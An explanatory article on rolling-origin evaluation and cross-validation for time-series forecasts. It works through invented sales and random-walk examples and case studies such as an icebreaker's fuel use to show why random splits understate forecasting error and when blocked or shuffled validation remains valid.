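# Rolling-origin evaluation: how to test forecasts on time-ordered data

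## What a forecast test is meant to measure

Rolling-origin evaluation is a way to estimate how large a forecasting model's errors will be once people rely on it. An analyst trains the model on data up to a certain date, compares its predictions for the next few periods with what happened, then moves the date forward and repeats. Retailers use forecasts to order stock, electricity companies to schedule generation, and insurers to set aside money for claims. They have to decide how far to trust a forecast before they know the outcome, with only past data to judge by.

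### The vocabulary, on twelve months of sales

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity in order of date. Here is an invented one, the number of units a small shop sold in each month of a year:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 103 | 108 | 112 | 111 | 115 | 120 | 118 | 123 | 128 | 126 |

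The forecast origin is the last date whose data a model may use for a forecast. If the owner plans the rest of the year at the end of September, the origin is September. The horizon is the number of periods from the origin to the period being forecast, so the October forecast has a horizon of 1 and the December forecast has a horizon of 3.

Analysts usually divide a series into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, say January to June. They keep the validation set, say July to September, out of the fitting and use it to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. They use the test set, October to December, only to measure the error of the finished model. People often fail to distinguish validation data from test data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, classify any data used for early stopping or choosing settings as development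 data, and reserve the word "test" for data that play no part in building the model.

Two properties of the series itself matter for what follows. Autocorrelation is correlation between values at nearby dates. In the shop's figures a strong month tends to sit next to another strong month, and the correlation between each month and the one before it comes to 0.74, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. A series is stationary when its mean, variance and autocorrelation do not change over time. The shop's series is not: it averages 106.3 units a month in the first half of the year and 121.7 in the second. (That climb also accounts for part of the 0.74.)

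Scoring needs a measure of error and something to compare it with. The simplest baseline is the persistence forecast, which predicts the last observed value for every future period. From the September origin it predicts 118 for October, November and December alike. The error is the actual value minus the forecast; in the notation of Hyndman, in *tsCV*, the manual page for a forecasting function in the R language, e(t+h) = y(t+h) − ŷ(t+h|t), where t is the origin and h the horizon. The shop sold 123, 128 and 126, so the errors are 5, 10 and 8. The squared errors are 25, 100 and 64. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, and it makes one large miss cost more than several small ones. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squares:

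MSE = (25 + 100 + 64) / 3 = 63

The MSE is in squared units of sales, which are hard for a shopkeeper to interpret. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is 7.9 units a month. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, note that analysts often prefer the RMSE because it is on the same scale as the data. They also warn against dismissing persistence as a benchmark that is easy to beat. On a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise averaging zero, no method can beat persistence except by chance.

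### The test has to match the use

A forecast test holds data back because a model that closely fits the data already in hand may still predict new data badly. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, retells an experience of the economist Milton Friedman. In 1945 Friedman fitted an equation to predict how long turbine-blade alloys would last under heat and stress. It matched the existing measurements very well, so he used it to recommend two new alloys, each of which it predicted would survive several hundred hours. In a laboratory at MIT, both ruptured in less than four hours.

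Armstrong's rule is that methods "should be tested in situations that resemble the actual situation". An analyst wants to know the average squared error of the forecasts a model will make in use, but can't compute it because the outcomes haven't happened yet. A test uses past cases instead. This works only if the test cases relate to the training data in the same way that future cases will relate to the data available when the forecasts are made.

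A test that measures the wrong thing can still give consistent results. Baygin and colleagues give an example from medical data, in which researchers cut brain-wave recordings into short segments. If segments from one patient land in both the training and test sets, the test measures performance on patients the model already has data for, but a hospital will want to use the model on new patients. Repeating the test with fresh shuffles makes the score steadier, but the score still doesn't measure performance on new patients.

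In a time series, the relation between test and training data depends mostly on where the gap lies. Suppose the November page of the shop's ledger goes missing. The October and December figures, 123 and 126, survive, and their average, 124.5, misses the true 128 by 3.5. This is interpolation, predicting a value that lies between observed ones. Now suppose the owner wants to predict the same November figure at the end of May. This is extrapolation, predicting beyond the range of the observed data. Persistence gives 112 and misses by 16. Extending the rise since January, 3 units a month, gives 130 and misses by only 2. The trend forecast did well because sales kept growing at about the same pace, which the data up to May could not guarantee. If sales had levelled off in June, persistence would have been more accurate. Interpolation avoids this risk because the October and December figures already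 reflect whatever happened over the summer.

Makers of environmental maps face the same problem in space. They measure something, such as forest biomass, at some sites and predict it everywhere else. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, report that randomly chosen test sites suit a map whose measured sites are randomly scattered, while test sites well apart from the training sites suit prediction for a new region. Most real maps fall somewhere between. They therefore look at how far each place on the map lies from the nearest measured site, and recommend splits that reproduce those distances between test and training sites. Where the measured sites were randomly scattered, tests on separated blocks were too hard and exaggerated the map's error.

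The distance from the available data also differs. The lost November is one month from the nearest data on either side, while next November is eleven months after the last observation, this December. If the owner wants a forecast for all of next year, the test has to cover horizons of 1 to 12 months. The shop cannot run that test with only twelve months of records. It needs at least thirteen, and even then it gets only one case at the 12-month horizon.

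The same data can therefore need different splits for different tasks. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the air around them, has separate tasks for prediction at later dates and at new places. Its validation data come from the year 2018 for the later dates, and from 20 randomly chosen measuring sites, about a tenth of the total, for the new places.

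### Three ways to divide the series

The diagram shows three kinds of test on the shop's year. Each row is one split, meaning a training set and its test set.

```
                        J F M A M J J A S O N D

Random split            o o X o o o X o o o X o

Single forward split    o o o o o o o o o X X X

Rolling-origin evaluation
  origin June           o o o o o o X X X . . .
  origin July           o o o o o o o X X X . .
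  origin August         o o o o o o o o X X X .
  origin September      o o o o o o o o o X X X

o = training    X = test    . = unused in this split
```

A random split assigns observations to training and test sets by chance, regardless of date. Here March, July and November fall into the test set, each with a training month on either side. Predicting each month as the average of its two neighbours gives an RMSE of 2.7 over the three months. The owner could not forecast next January this way, because the method would need next February's sales. Hewamalage and colleagues describe random splitting as turning a forecasting problem into one of filling in missing values. It is therefore a sensible test for filling in the lost ledger page, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) finds it adequate for typical datasets with no time structure. When used to test forecasts, however, it usually underestimates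 the error.

A single forward split makes one cut in time, with everything before it for training and everything after it for testing. It respects time order and takes little compute. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that studies of foundation models (large models trained in advance on many series) typically still use one cut per series. However, the result depends on a single date. For the same shop, persistence has an RMSE of 7.9 over the three months after September, but moving the cut back to August lowers it to 5.1. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, points out that an outlier or a sudden change of level after the cut can make a poor model score better than a more suitable one.

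Rolling-origin evaluation scores forecasts from several successive origins, each made using only data up to its origin. The four origins in the diagram yield twelve persistence errors, which give an MSE of 42.5 and an RMSE of 6.5 when weighted equally. The RMSE grows with the forecast distance, from 4.2 one month ahead to 7.1 at two months and 7.8 at three. An owner who reorders every month should look at the one-month figure, while one who orders a quarter at a time needs all three. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses the same method on a larger scale. It places 48 origins a week apart and forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses from each, which makes 54,720 forecasts for every model configuration.

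Adding origins does not add a proportionate amount of new evidence. Three of the four splits above test September, so an unusual September would worsen three scores at once. For this reason, Armstrong cautions that the forecasts are not independent observations. However many origins are used, the test also draws on only one history. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) points out that this history is one realisation of a random process, and a model may happen to suit the particular order in which events occurred.

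The single cut at September tests the forecast on three of the shop's twelve months, and the rolling origins together test it on six. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into K parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. It covers all twelve months, but only by training on months that come after the ones it tests. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) treats the conflict between enough training data, wide test coverage and respect for time order as a kind of conservation law.

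### Tashman's review and the method's many names

Forecasters used rolling origins well before anyone systematically analysed the options. Armstrong dates published uses to at least the early 1970s, and Hewamalage and colleagues name a 1972 paper by Armstrong and Grohman as one of the first descriptions of the method. *Sliding simulation* (1990) proposed choosing a model separately for each forecast horizon, based on the models' accuracy on data not used to fit them.

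The systematic treatment came from Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, a review in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. ("Out-of-sample" means on data that the model did not train on.) Researchers had paid attention to which series and which error measures to use, Tashman observed, but had not formally analysed how to carry out the tests, and this made studies hard to replicate and compare. The review set out the choices:

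- whether the origin stays fixed or rolls forward;
- whether the analyst, when new data arrive, updates the model or recalibrates it;
- whether the training window is fixed or rolls along with the origin;
- whether to use one test period or several.

Updating means feeding October's sales into the existing model without changing its coefficients. Recalibrating means refitting the model with October included. For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, recalibration and multiple test periods. Hewamalage and colleagues later reported that users of traditional statistical models normally refit at every origin, while users of machine-learning models mostly feed in the new data and retrain only occasionally.

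Rolling-origin evaluation has a confusing number of names. Statisticians often call it time-series cross-validation, which Hyndman's function abbreviates to tsCV. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* uses "walk-forward method" as a synonym. Armstrong calls it successive updating, with "rolling horizon" and "moving origin" as alternatives, and Packt's *Performing forward-chaining cross-validation* uses the name in its title. Researchers who work on data streams call it prequential evaluation, or interleaved-test-then-train. Econometricians call it pseudo-out-of-sample analysis, "pseudo" because the analyst already has the data treated as the future. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, thinks they use it too readily when they want to compare models rather than forecasts, since simpler and more compelling full-sample comparisons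 exist for that purpose.

The main other names for the single forward split are fixed-origin evaluation and last-block hold-out. "Rolling" means different things in "rolling origin", where the forecast date moves, and "rolling window", where the training set keeps a constant length by dropping its oldest data as the date moves. A rolling window is also called a sliding window. A rolling-origin evaluation can use either a rolling window or an expanding window, which keeps all the past data. The four splits in the diagram use an expanding window.

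## Why a random split understates forecasting error

Under a random split, most test points have training data from shortly before and shortly after them. A forecast can use only earlier data, and the gap between the latest data and the point being predicted grows with the forecast horizon. Two invented series with rules simple enough to check by hand show how much this changes the measured error.

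### A random walk

Take a random walk whose steps average zero and have a variance of 1. If y(t) is the value at time t and e(t) is the step that leads to it, then y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t). Suppose a random split puts y(t) in the test set and leaves y(t−1) and y(t+1) in training. The best prediction of the missing value is the average of those two, and its error is

y(t) − [y(t−1) + y(t+1)] / 2 = [e(t) − e(t+1)] / 2

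The two steps are independent, so the variance of this error is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The error has mean zero, so the expected squared error is also 0.5.

Now forecast from the end of the series. Persistence is the best available method on a random walk, and its error at horizon h is the sum of the h steps still to come, with variance h. Over horizons 1 to 12 the average is

(1 + 2 + … + 12) / 12 = 78 / 12 = 6.5

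The random split understates the squared error by a factor of 13. A forecast one step ahead has an error variance of 1, and also knowing the value after the target cuts it to 0.5, which accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 6.5 comes from forecasting more than one step ahead, so the split would understate the squared error of one-step forecasts by only a factor of 2.

In practice, a random split also withholds some of the neighbours. If the nearest training points are a steps before the missing value and b steps after it, the error variance is ab / (a + b). The same formula applies to each value in a run of missing values with known data at each end.

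| Task on the random walk | Average error variance |
|---|---|
| One missing value, both neighbours known | 0.50 |
| Random split with 20% of a long series withheld | 0.58 |
| Twelve missing values in a row, known at both ends | 2.33 |
| Forecasts 1 to 12 steps ahead | 6.50 |

### A trend with autocorrelated noise

If a random split shrank every model's error by the same factor, it would still pick the right model. The second series shows that it may not. It rises by 0.5 per step and carries noise u(t) that fades slowly:

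y(t) = 0.5t + u(t), where u(t) = 0.9u(t−1) + e(t)

Statisticians call this kind of noise AR(1), for first-order autoregressive. The shocks e(t) again have variance 1. The variance V of the noise satisfies V = 0.81V + 1, so V = 1 / 0.19 = 5.26. Noise values k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9 to the power k.

We compare two models. The neighbour model averages the closest training values before and after the target date, or repeats the last training value if there is no later one. The other model is a straight trend line, which has the correct slope in this example.

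Under a random split the neighbour model gets the trend for free, because the average of the trend one step before and one step after is the trend at the point itself. Only noise remains in its error, u(t) − [u(t−1) + u(t+1)] / 2, with variance

5.26 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0.81/2 − 2 × 0.9) = 5.26 × 0.105 = 0.55

The trend line misses by the whole of the noise, so its MSE is 5.26. The neighbour model looks almost ten times as good.

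Twelve steps ahead, the neighbour model repeats the last value and so misses 12 × 0.5 = 6 units of trend, which adds 36 to its mean squared error. The change in the noise over those steps adds another 2 × 5.26 × (1 − 0.9¹²) = 7.55, for a total of 43.6. The trend line's mean squared error is still 5.26.

| | Neighbour model, MSE | Trend line, MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.55 | 5.26 |
| 1 step ahead | 1.30 | 5.26 |
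| 3 steps ahead | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| 4 steps ahead | 7.62 | 5.26 |
| 12 steps ahead | 43.55 | 5.26 |

The neighbour model forecasts better than the line up to three steps ahead and worse from the fourth step on, but the random-split row does not show where this changes. The figures slightly understate the line's error, because a real analyst has to estimate the slope. With 100 observations, the estimated line would have an MSE of about 8.3 at twelve steps, still less than a fifth of the neighbour model's. The best possible forecast at twelve steps is the true line plus 28% (0.9¹²) of the last observed deviation from it, and its MSE is 4.84.

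A standard decomposition shows where the neighbour model's advantage went. The expected squared error equals the squared bias, plus the variance of the target, plus the variance of the prediction, minus twice the covariance between target and prediction:

random split: 0 + 5.26 + 4.76 − 9.47 = 0.55

twelve steps ahead: 36 + 5.26 + 5.26 − 2.97 = 43.55

The covariance term lowers the measured error when predictions move with the target, and the neighbours of a withheld point move with it closely. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, used this decomposition to prove that cross-validation is unbiased whenever the test points and their training data have the same joint distribution as the future points and the data used to predict them. Correlation does not by itself make cross-validation biased, and they criticise the common habit of avoiding it wherever data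 are correlated. The problem arises when the training data carry more information about the test points than they will carry about the points the model has to predict in use. Their proof covers squared error. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the analysis to classification and gives a formula for the bias that holds for any model.

The size of the effect depends on the time between observations. If the analyst keeps only every twelfth observation of the second series, the correlation between neighbouring values falls from 0.9 to 0.28, and the neighbour model's random-split error rises from 0.55 to 5.13, about the same as the trend line's. Random splits therefore understate error most for readings taken every second or minute, and much less for daily or monthly figures.

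### Why trees and neighbour models gain most

A decision tree splits its training data into groups at thresholds, such as "month later than July", and predicts the average training value of the group a new case falls into. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. As *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains, a forest's predictions outside the range of the training data therefore stay close to the values of the nearest training samples. A nearest-neighbour model has the same limit because it averages the most similar training cases.

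Suppose we train a forest on the shop's sales from January to September, with the month's number as its only input. Every later month falls in the same compartment as September, so the forest predicts the same number for all of them. That number can't exceed 120, the highest sales figure in training, but the shop sold 126 in December. A random split that withholds July doesn't reveal this limit, because July's true figure was 115 and the forest predicts a figure close to those of June (111) and August (120).

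Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The sum may stray slightly outside the training range, but it is still flat beyond the last threshold. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) works around this by using trees to set the parameters of a forecasting model, whose output can then leave the training range. An older remedy is differencing, which means predicting the change from one period to the next instead of the level. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any machine-learning method can use it. An analyst who relies on a random split cannot tell that the model needs differencing.

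Flexible models also gain from a random split because they can store individual training cases. Neighbouring hours share the same weather (*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, 2026), so shuffling hourly solar output puts near-copies of the test hours into training. A random forest can store these near-copies and return their values as forecasts, whereas a linear model with few coefficients can't, so its random-split score gains little.

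*TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of eight industrial prediction tasks such as delivery times and loan defaults, shows the pattern across model types. Its creators cut the data three times by date and three times at random, with equal sizes, and averaged the results over 15 training runs. XGBoost's lead over the other models shrank on the tests from later dates. Models that look up similar training cases had beaten boosted trees on earlier benchmarks, yet on this one they ranked below a plain neural network on average. The creators suspect gradual change over time, which makes old cases less useful for predicting new ones, though they also suspect the large number of noisy input columns. (Picking the validation set at random is a different matter, and Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that it helped neighbour-based models most.)

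Researchers often cannot check for this because datasets lack the timestamps needed to split by date. *TabReD* reviewed 100 datasets from existing benchmarks and judged that 53 probably drift over time, but only 15 came with timestamps.

### Fuel use on an icebreaker

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker *Sir Wilfrid Laurier*, taken once a second between August 2024 and June 2025. Keeping only steady cruising left 3.9 million rows. The models estimate the main engines' fuel flow from speed, wind, waves and the ship's draft (how deep it sits in the water). Past fuel readings are not inputs, because a planner has none for a voyage that has not started.

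They trained each model twice with default settings, once on a random 80% of the rows and once on the earliest 80%, and tested it each time on the remaining 20%. Their main score is R², the share of the variation in the test data that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than always predicting the test data's average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

| Model | R², random split | R², split by date | RMSE, random split (litres/hour) | RMSE, split by date (litres/hour) |
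|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17.4 | 187.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23.1 | 169.0 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77.2 | 65.0 |

Ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small, did much worse than the two tree models under the random split but much better under the split by date. The forest's typical error grew almost elevenfold. Even a physical formula with three fitted coefficients, based on the cube of the speed and the draft, beat both tree models on the later data, with an RMSE of 86.1.

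The team repeated the random split with ten different shuffles, and the RMSE of every model varied by less than 0.1 litres per hour, so the result doesn't depend on one shuffle. The reversal remained after tuning with splits that kept time in order, so poor settings don't explain it either. XGBoost then reached an R² between 0.00 and 0.69 on the later data, depending on the tuning scheme, against 0.84 for ridge with the same inputs.

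Chittamuru and colleagues give two reasons why the tree models failed. First, such models cannot extrapolate. In a version of the test with an extra speed measurement, actual fuel flow ranged from about 230 to 1,150 litres per hour, while the forest's predictions stayed between roughly 450 and 850. Second, the draft took several values in the training period but stayed at 5.995 metres throughout the test period. It was among the three most influential inputs for both tree models, so much of what they had fitted could not help them tell one test hour from another.

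Both reasons limit how far the result generalizes. It comes from one ship over eleven months, split by time only once, and the test period contained only one loading condition. Chittamuru and colleagues acknowledge that a record with more ships and seasons might narrow the gap or reverse it. The ridge model's improvement on later data also suggests that the last stretch happened to suit a linear model. The random-split scores are still not reliable forecasts of performance on the next voyage, since they would have been just as high whatever that stretch contained.

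High random-split scores are common in this field. Most of the earlier studies the paper reviews shuffled their rows, and one reported an R² of 0.9977 for an oil tanker from just over four days of one-second readings.

### Cases where the difference is small

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, found a much weaker effect in online advertising. The task was to predict which of 40.4 million advertisements shown over ten days in October 2014 people clicked. Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days and tested them on each of the next four, then shifted all the dates one day later and repeated the process. For comparison, Liu also trained and tested the same models on a random split of all ten days.

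The score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the first day after the first training window, the random split overstated the AUC of all three models by about 0.014; for logistic regression, it gave 0.746 when the AUC on that day was 0.732. Over that window's four test days, the difference ranged from −0.004 to +0.016, so the random split slightly understated AUC on some days. When the training window moved one day later, the difference was between −0.0009 and +0.0008 on the first test day, but 0.009 to 0.019 on the third and fourth. Some of the initial 0.014 difference may also reflect training size, because the random split trained on 20% more rows than the first window did.

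Shuffling more regularly understated calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual click rates. In one set of runs, the random split gave the lower calibration error in 22 of 24 comparisons. For logistic regression, it put the error on the first test day at little more than half its true size with both training windows. That would matter to an advertiser who bids according to predicted click rates, even on days when the AUC barely changed.

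The difference from the ship probably comes from how similar neighbouring rows are. Two consecutive seconds at sea are almost the same observation, whereas two consecutive advertisements usually go to different people on different pages. The inputs to Liu's models describe the site, the device and the hour of the day but not the date, and the daily click rate moved between 15% and 18% with no steady trend. A model therefore has little to copy from neighbouring rows and little trend to extrapolate, though Liu did not test this explanation.

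Stanford MSE 125's *Backtesting and Time Series Validation*, a chapter of course notes, contains an even milder case. A linear model predicts each day's air quality in Los Angeles from the previous day's value, two recent averages and the day of the year. Its R² is 0.664 under a random split and 0.686 when it trains on 2021 and 2022 and tests on 2023, but its average absolute error also rises, from 15.4 to 16.4 index points. The notes call the random split a leak because the days next to each test day are in training. Yet a model with five coefficients can't memorize those days, and both tests use one-day-ahead forecasts, so the model could gain little from the leak. Shuffled cross-validation can also be valid for autoregressive models like this one, provided that their errors show no leftover pattern. The split by date was still the more useful test because it covered a whole later year,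 on which persistence had an average error of 16.1, slightly better than the model's.

### When a random split is the right test

A random split is the right test when a model will fill scattered gaps in the record it was trained on. If the icebreaker's fuel meter occasionally drops a reading and someone wants to complete the log, the forest's R² of 0.99 is the relevant figure and the forest is the model to use. A split in time would be the wrong test for this task. On the random walk, it would overstate the squared error of filling in single missing values by a factor of 13.

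The gaps in the test have to resemble the gaps in the data. When a meter fails for an hour at a time, there are no readings from neighbouring seconds to copy. In the random walk table, the error is 2.33 for a gap of twelve steps, compared with 0.5 for a gap of one. For such a meter, the test should withhold whole hours and keep data on both sides for training.

Map makers face the same choice, and it can greatly change how accurate a map appears. One study that Linnenbrink and colleagues cite obtained an R² of 0.62 for a global map of a leaf property with random cross-validation, but 0.30 with test sites kept apart from the training sites.

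When sampled sites are clustered, random cross-validation makes maps look much more accurate than they are. Wadoux and others found this in their own simulation, although Linnenbrink and colleagues recount that their 2021 paper argued for giving up spatially separated tests altogether. The paper's objection was that these tests create extrapolation where the map requires none, which is a fair complaint when sites are randomly scattered. Forecasting is like an extreme case of clustered sites, because all the data come before the period being forecast.

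A random split can suit grouped data as well as data with no time structure. Rabinowicz and Rosset show that ordinary cross-validation is unbiased for predicting new members of groups already in the training set. It is biased if, for example, an analyst collects data on a set of cities at one time and predicts for the same cities at another, because each city's peculiarities may have changed in between.

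*Prediction & Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data* (2020) criticises researchers who report random, location-based and date-based scores side by side without saying which one is relevant to their question. The ship's operators could well need two of these scores. They need a test with scattered gaps to repair last month's fuel log and a test on later dates to plan next month's voyage. On the icebreaker's data, a different model scores best on each test.

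## When shuffled or blocked cross-validation is still valid

Shuffling can put future observations into the data used to predict the past, but this doesn't show that the resulting error estimate is wrong. Many forecasters treat splitting by date as a rule without exceptions, usually for this reason, which appears in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), a study of COVID-19 forecasts for Ontario. Splitting by date also leaves less data for training and testing. The shop's four rolling origins left half the year untested, and the earliest had only six months to train on, while four-fold cross-validation would train on nine months each time.

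Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction* that ordinary K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. Purely autoregressive models are common and predict a series only from its own earlier values.

### From a series to a table

To fit such a model with a general machine-learning method, the analyst first turns the series into a table. Each row holds one value to predict and the few values just before it, called its lags. The shop's sales climb all year, so the table below uses month-to-month changes, with three lags.

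| Month | Change to predict | 1 month earlier | 2 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | +4 | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| June | −1 | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| July | +4 | −1 | +4 | +5 |
| August | +5 | +4 | −1 | +4 |
| September | −2 | +5 | +4 | −1 |
| October | +5 | −2 | +5 | +4 |
| November | +5 | +5 | −2 | +5 |
| December | −2 | +5 | +5 | −2 |

Cross-validation then shuffles rows, and each row contains its own history. In the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Christoph Bergmeir notes that many forecasting techniques process a series in order and have trouble when values are missing. Shuffling whole rows avoids this problem.

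If the July row is in the test set, July's +4 is still in the training data as an input in the August, September and October rows. This looks like leakage, but whether it does harm depends on the model's errors.

### Why uncorrelated errors are enough

Write the value to predict as y = g(x) + e, where x is the row of lags, g is the best possible prediction from those lags, and e is the part that no model could have predicted from them. The analyst fits a model ĝ without the row in question. Its error on that row is e + g(x) − ĝ(x), and the expected square of that error has three parts:

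E[e²] + E[(g(x) − ĝ(x))²] + 2E[e(g(x) − ĝ(x))]

The first is unavoidable noise, and the second measures how far the fitted model is from the best one. Both are nearly the same for a withheld row as for a real forecast, as long as the series is stationary, so that withheld rows look like future ones. (Cross-validation trains on slightly fewer rows, which makes the second part a little larger.)

The third part is zero in a real forecast, because e hasn't happened yet and cannot have influenced ĝ. In cross-validation it turns negative if the training rows contain information about the withheld row's e, which makes the measured error too low. When errors are correlated, the June and August rows contain information about July's error, and a model fitted to them picks it up. When errors are uncorrelated, these neighbouring rows contain no more information about July's error than any other rows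 do.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, found a gap in this argument. July's e is part of July's value, which is an input in the next three rows, so it affects the coefficients fitted to those rows. Lusompa showed that for a simple autoregression the third part is not zero in general, even when the model is exactly right and the average of the next error doesn't depend on past errors. The last row of the table is an exception, because no later row contains its value. The size of the bias also differs between candidate models, so in principle it can change which one is selected.

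The bias disappears as the series gets longer, but Lusompa gives no figure for its size in a short one. *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* (2017) gives a separate large-sample argument that the K-fold estimate converges to the true error. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, object that large-sample results don't account for how much chance variation affects accuracy in a limited sample. This is a problem because analysts most want the extra data that cross-validation provides when the series is short. The safest reading is that the 2018 result is a good approximation, with no guarantee of how good it is for fifty observations.

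The result also concerns forecasts one step ahead. If a model predicts two months ahead directly, the error in its August forecast, made in June, includes the surprises of July and August. The error in its September forecast, made in July, includes those of August and September. Both errors include August's surprise, so they are correlated even if the model is perfect. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, found that leave-one-out cross-validation (K-fold with one observation in each part) gives a biased estimate of multi-step forecast error.

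### What too few lags do

The slowly fading noise from the previous section, without the trend, is u(t) = 0.9u(t−1) + e(t), where the shocks e(t) have variance 1. A model with one lag has the right form, so its errors are the shocks, which are uncorrelated. Its expected squared error is close to 1 both in shuffled cross-validation and in one-step forecasts.

Without the lag, the model can only predict the average of its training values, and its errors have a correlation of about 0.9 from one step to the next. With 100 observations, shuffled ten-fold cross-validation gives an expected squared error of 4.45. Used as a forecast, the average of all 100 values has an expected squared error of 5.22 one step ahead and 6.17 far into the future. Cross-validation underestimates these errors by 15% and 28% respectively, because each withheld value has close neighbours in the training data that pull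 the average towards it.

The icebreaker models had no lags either, so whatever made the engines burn more fuel than predicted in one second was still there in the next. The models' failure under a split by date therefore doesn't contradict Bergmeir and colleagues.

Too many lags do much less harm. A model with five lags can set four of the coefficients to nearly zero and reproduce the right one-lag model, so its errors are still close to uncorrelated. Any harm from the extra lags is ordinary overfitting, which raises the second part of the error, and cross-validation measures that correctly. *lassopack* (2019), which describes a set of regression tools for the Stata statistics program, advises that K-fold cross-validation is usable on autoregressions with too many lags, provided that nothing else is badly wrong with them.

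### Checking the errors with a Ljung-Box test

The condition is easy to test. The analyst fits the model to the whole series, takes the residuals (the errors on the data it was fitted to), and measures the correlation between residuals one step apart, two steps apart and so on. The Ljung-Box test combines the first m of these correlations into one number:

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + rₘ²/(n − m)]

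Here n is the number of residuals and rₖ is the correlation between residuals k steps apart. If the true errors are uncorrelated, Q is usually small.

Suppose the shop's owner predicts each month as the previous month plus the average rise, 2.36 units. This model has no lags of the changes. Its eleven residuals run +1.6, −3.4, +2.6, +1.6, −3.4, +1.6, +2.6, −4.4, +2.6, +2.6, −4.4, and their correlations at one, two and three steps are −0.459, −0.409 and 0.700. So

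Q = 11 × 13 × (0.459²/10 + 0.409²/9 + 0.700²/8) = 14.4

If the errors were uncorrelated, Q computed from three correlations would exceed 7.8 only about one time in twenty, so the model fails the test. The 7.8 cutoff is an approximation for long series, though, and eleven residuals are very few. Sales dip in March, June, September and December. From June on, each dip follows two rises in a row, so a model with two lags can already use the pattern. The third lag in the table above adds the change from the same point in the previous three-month cycle.

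Hyndman's forecasting software for R includes this check. In *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman describe a function that runs K-fold cross-validation and applies a Ljung-Box test to the residuals, with 24 lags by default. A significant result means that the model underfits, and they then advise against using the cross-validated errors, which may be too low. Passing the test does not show that a model is good, because an overfitted model will usually pass. The cross-validation score reveals overfitting.

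### Blocks and gaps

Several schemes keep the efficiency of cross-validation but put some distance between the test data and the training data. The diagram shows one split from each scheme, using the shop's year of data.

```
                           J F M A M J J A S O N D

Shuffled K-fold, K = 4     o X o o o X o o X o o o
Blocked K-fold, K = 4      o o o o o o X X X o o o
h-block, h = 2             o o o - - X - - o o o o
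hv-block, h = 2, v = 1     o o o - - X X X - - o o

o = training    X = test    - = left out of both
```

Blocked cross-validation cuts the series into K runs of consecutive observations instead of shuffling it. Most test points then have no training data next to them, though those at the edges of a run still do.

The h-block method tests one observation at a time and drops the h observations on each side of it from training. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) proposes the same kind of gap for models whose errors are correlated because the models are only approximately correct. Racine showed in 2000 that h-block validation may not select the best model even with unlimited data. His remedy, hv-block, tests a run of 2v + 1 observations and drops h on each side of the run. In the diagram, testing 3 of the 12 months and dropping 4 leaves 5 for training.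 The run then moves forward one month at a time, which gives ten splits.

Testing one observation at a time means fitting the model thousands of times on a long series, so researchers usually use blocked K-fold, which needs fewer fits, and drop h observations on each side of the test block. Setting h to the number of lags removes every training row that has a test value among its inputs. Another variant shuffles first and then drops the training rows near each test point, but it can leave too little data to train on.

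The fading-noise example shows the effect of blocks and gaps. It again uses the model that can only predict the average, with 100 observations split into ten parts.

| Scheme | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 4.45 |
| Blocked | 5.04 |
| Blocked, with five values dropped on each side | 5.54 |
| Actual forecast, one step ahead | 5.22 |
| Actual forecast, far ahead | 6.17 |

Blocking removes about three quarters of the shortfall on the one-step forecast. Adding a gap overcorrects, because the nearest training value is then at least six steps away. Neither scheme helps with a change in the series itself, because both still train on data from after the test period.

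### Trials on simulated and real series

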